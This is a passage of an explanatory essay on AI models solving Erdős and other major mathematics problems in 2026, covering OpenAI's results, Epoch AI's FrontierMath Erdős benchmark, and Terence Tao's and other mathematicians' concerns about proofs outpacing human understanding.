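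As in January, it is hard to know how many other attempts failed. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes OpenAI as saying that it tested a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems", without giving the number.

### OpenAI's results in August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of its next model, Astra. Two of them settled three Erdős problems, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

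Problem #183 concerns a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of k colours. The problem is to find how many points the set can have before some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. The limit is 5 points with two colours and 16 with three. The new result shows that the limit grows faster than any exponential function of k. The other two problems, #146 and #180, concern how many lines a network can have without containing a given pattern.

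Experts had tried #183 and #146, which Bloom ranks with the unit distance problem as famous questions. OpenAI says finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, but it calls the ten a selection, so that figure may not include the problems the model failed to solve.

### Sixty-eight hard problems

Epoch AI created its benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, partly in response to such selective evidence. Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. The 68 conjectures he chose were about a tenth of the problems open in August 2026. He roughly estimated that AI had previously solved three to five problems of this quality, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

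Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. In the launch results of 1 September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Counting these, it solved five.

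| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| #74 | Colouring infinite networks | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| #126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| #548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | Growth rates in extremal graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

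Erdős posed #1 in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of 2 work, so for n = 4 we can take 1, 2, 4 and 8. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, with a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had a maximum of about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the maximum can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

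The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, most of it spent on failures. Of the 63 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra didn't solve, 56 had between two and five complete attempts each, for a total of 172. It solved #74 every time. These repeated successes fit the pattern from January, when a model's chances depended far more on the problem than on the number of tries. More attempts sometimes helped too, since it solved two problems in only one of three attempts.

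Other people and AI systems were working on the same problems. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions by any person or AI system. OpenAI's October release had solved many of them at once.

The 3 percent and 25 percent figures measure different things, so they can't be read as a rise from one to the other. The 3 percent is what one model solved in a single attempt under fixed limits. The 17 include anybody's solution, with any number of attempts, any budget and any amount of human help, so the count can only go up. GPT-6 Astra disproved #1 during the official run, but the result didn't count toward its score because it cost $405.

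Requiring Lean widens the gap further. The AI's proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model that found the same proof under the benchmark's rules would probably have scored nothing for it.

The 17 problems are a better test of Tao's description because Bloom picked them in advance and most had received a great deal of attention. A quarter of them had solutions within about two months. Some of the arguments may still prove simple. Bloom and Adamczewski describe the disproof of #74 as elementary, and they warn that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed can solve even a famously difficult problem.

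### The rest of mathematics

OpenAI's October release, unlike its August one, included the number of problems tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published papers on 372 of them. That is a rate of 9 percent, or about 6 percent counting only the 63 percent of the 372 that OpenAI describes as fully solved. Neither rate is directly comparable with January's one or two percent, because the problems were not all Erdős's, but *On mass-produced math* describes the 4,000 as major open problems. Four days after the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

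The most famous results came from outside Bloom's list. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most discussed problems in mathematics as recently resolved, all within six months. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, so obscurity can't explain these successes. Lucky counterexamples don't explain most of them either, since counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

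### What readers inferred from the January problems

Tao's claim was about the January problems and the tools available that month, and later results don't make those problems any harder. A variant of #397 was an olympiad-selection question, and the proof of #728 is close to Pomerance's.

Bloom writes that discussion of the early AI solutions led some people to assume that all Erdős problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. To correct this, he published a list of his "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April, which included the unit distance problem. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, and was surprised when it did so a month later.

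The January evidence showed the limits of only one generation of AI tools, so it never supported the conclusion that AI would remain limited to problems experts had ignored. Gowers made a better forecast in May, when he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

Tao wrote in January that the successes were "not yet a harbinger" of the median Erdős problem coming within reach. This described the tools accurately but was too cautious as guidance about the next few months, since an AI disproved one of the most famous Erdős conjectures four months later. But Tao was referring to the median problem, and 652 problems were still open in August. Bloom considered only about a tenth of them important and difficult enough for his benchmark.

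AI solved the unit distance problem while hundreds of less prominent questions remained open, so it hadn't worked its way up from the easiest problems to the hardest. This may be partly because companies spent more computing power on famous problems. It may also be because a problem's fame is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, which would fit Tao's description in March of problems as walls in the dark whose heights nobody can see.

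### Tao's later concerns

In January Tao worried that people would make too much of easy successes, but by September he accepted that the successes were major and worried about their effect on mathematics. On 11 September he and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, which he introduced on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They also said that AI companies' use of problems as benchmarks was detrimental to mathematics and the people in it.

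Tao explained his reasoning in his October slides. Mathematics had always operated under "proof scarcity", when proofs were rare and usually needed expert skill, so solving problems was a fairly accurate proxy for more valuable long-term goals. Tao argues that now that proofs are abundant, the proxy is misaligned with those goals, and pursuing solutions alone does active harm.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) identifies understanding as the goal that the proxy stood for, and considers answers useful but not the main point of mathematics. People who proved hard theorems without AI nearly always came to understand something new, but a model can now produce a proof before anyone has understood anything.

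The amount of unread mathematics was already growing. Bloom told Quanta Magazine in August that people were posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or ever would. OpenAI's October release added 722 papers in one day, including a 199-page one on the Riemann zeta function. Lean can do much of the checking, and 42 percent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, but it does little to help people understand the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom could be confident that the five benchmark solutions were correct, but said mathematicians had not yet properly "digested" them.

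Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI* (2026) reports Tao's warning that AI is producing proofs faster than people can understand them. It also reports that he is concerned about young researchers and wants mathematicians to change how they evaluate and publish discoveries.

The concern about young researchers follows from Tao's remark to Patel in March that people develop their sense of what is true and provable by working on problems. If so, an AI solution can use up a good problem before anyone has learned much from it. Tao's slides describe the supply of mathematical questions as infinite, but questions that are easy to state, hard to answer and rewarding to work on are much rarer, and Erdős spent a lifetime collecting them.

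Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped working on them. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. The magazine reported in the same article that Tao had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to get on with his own work.
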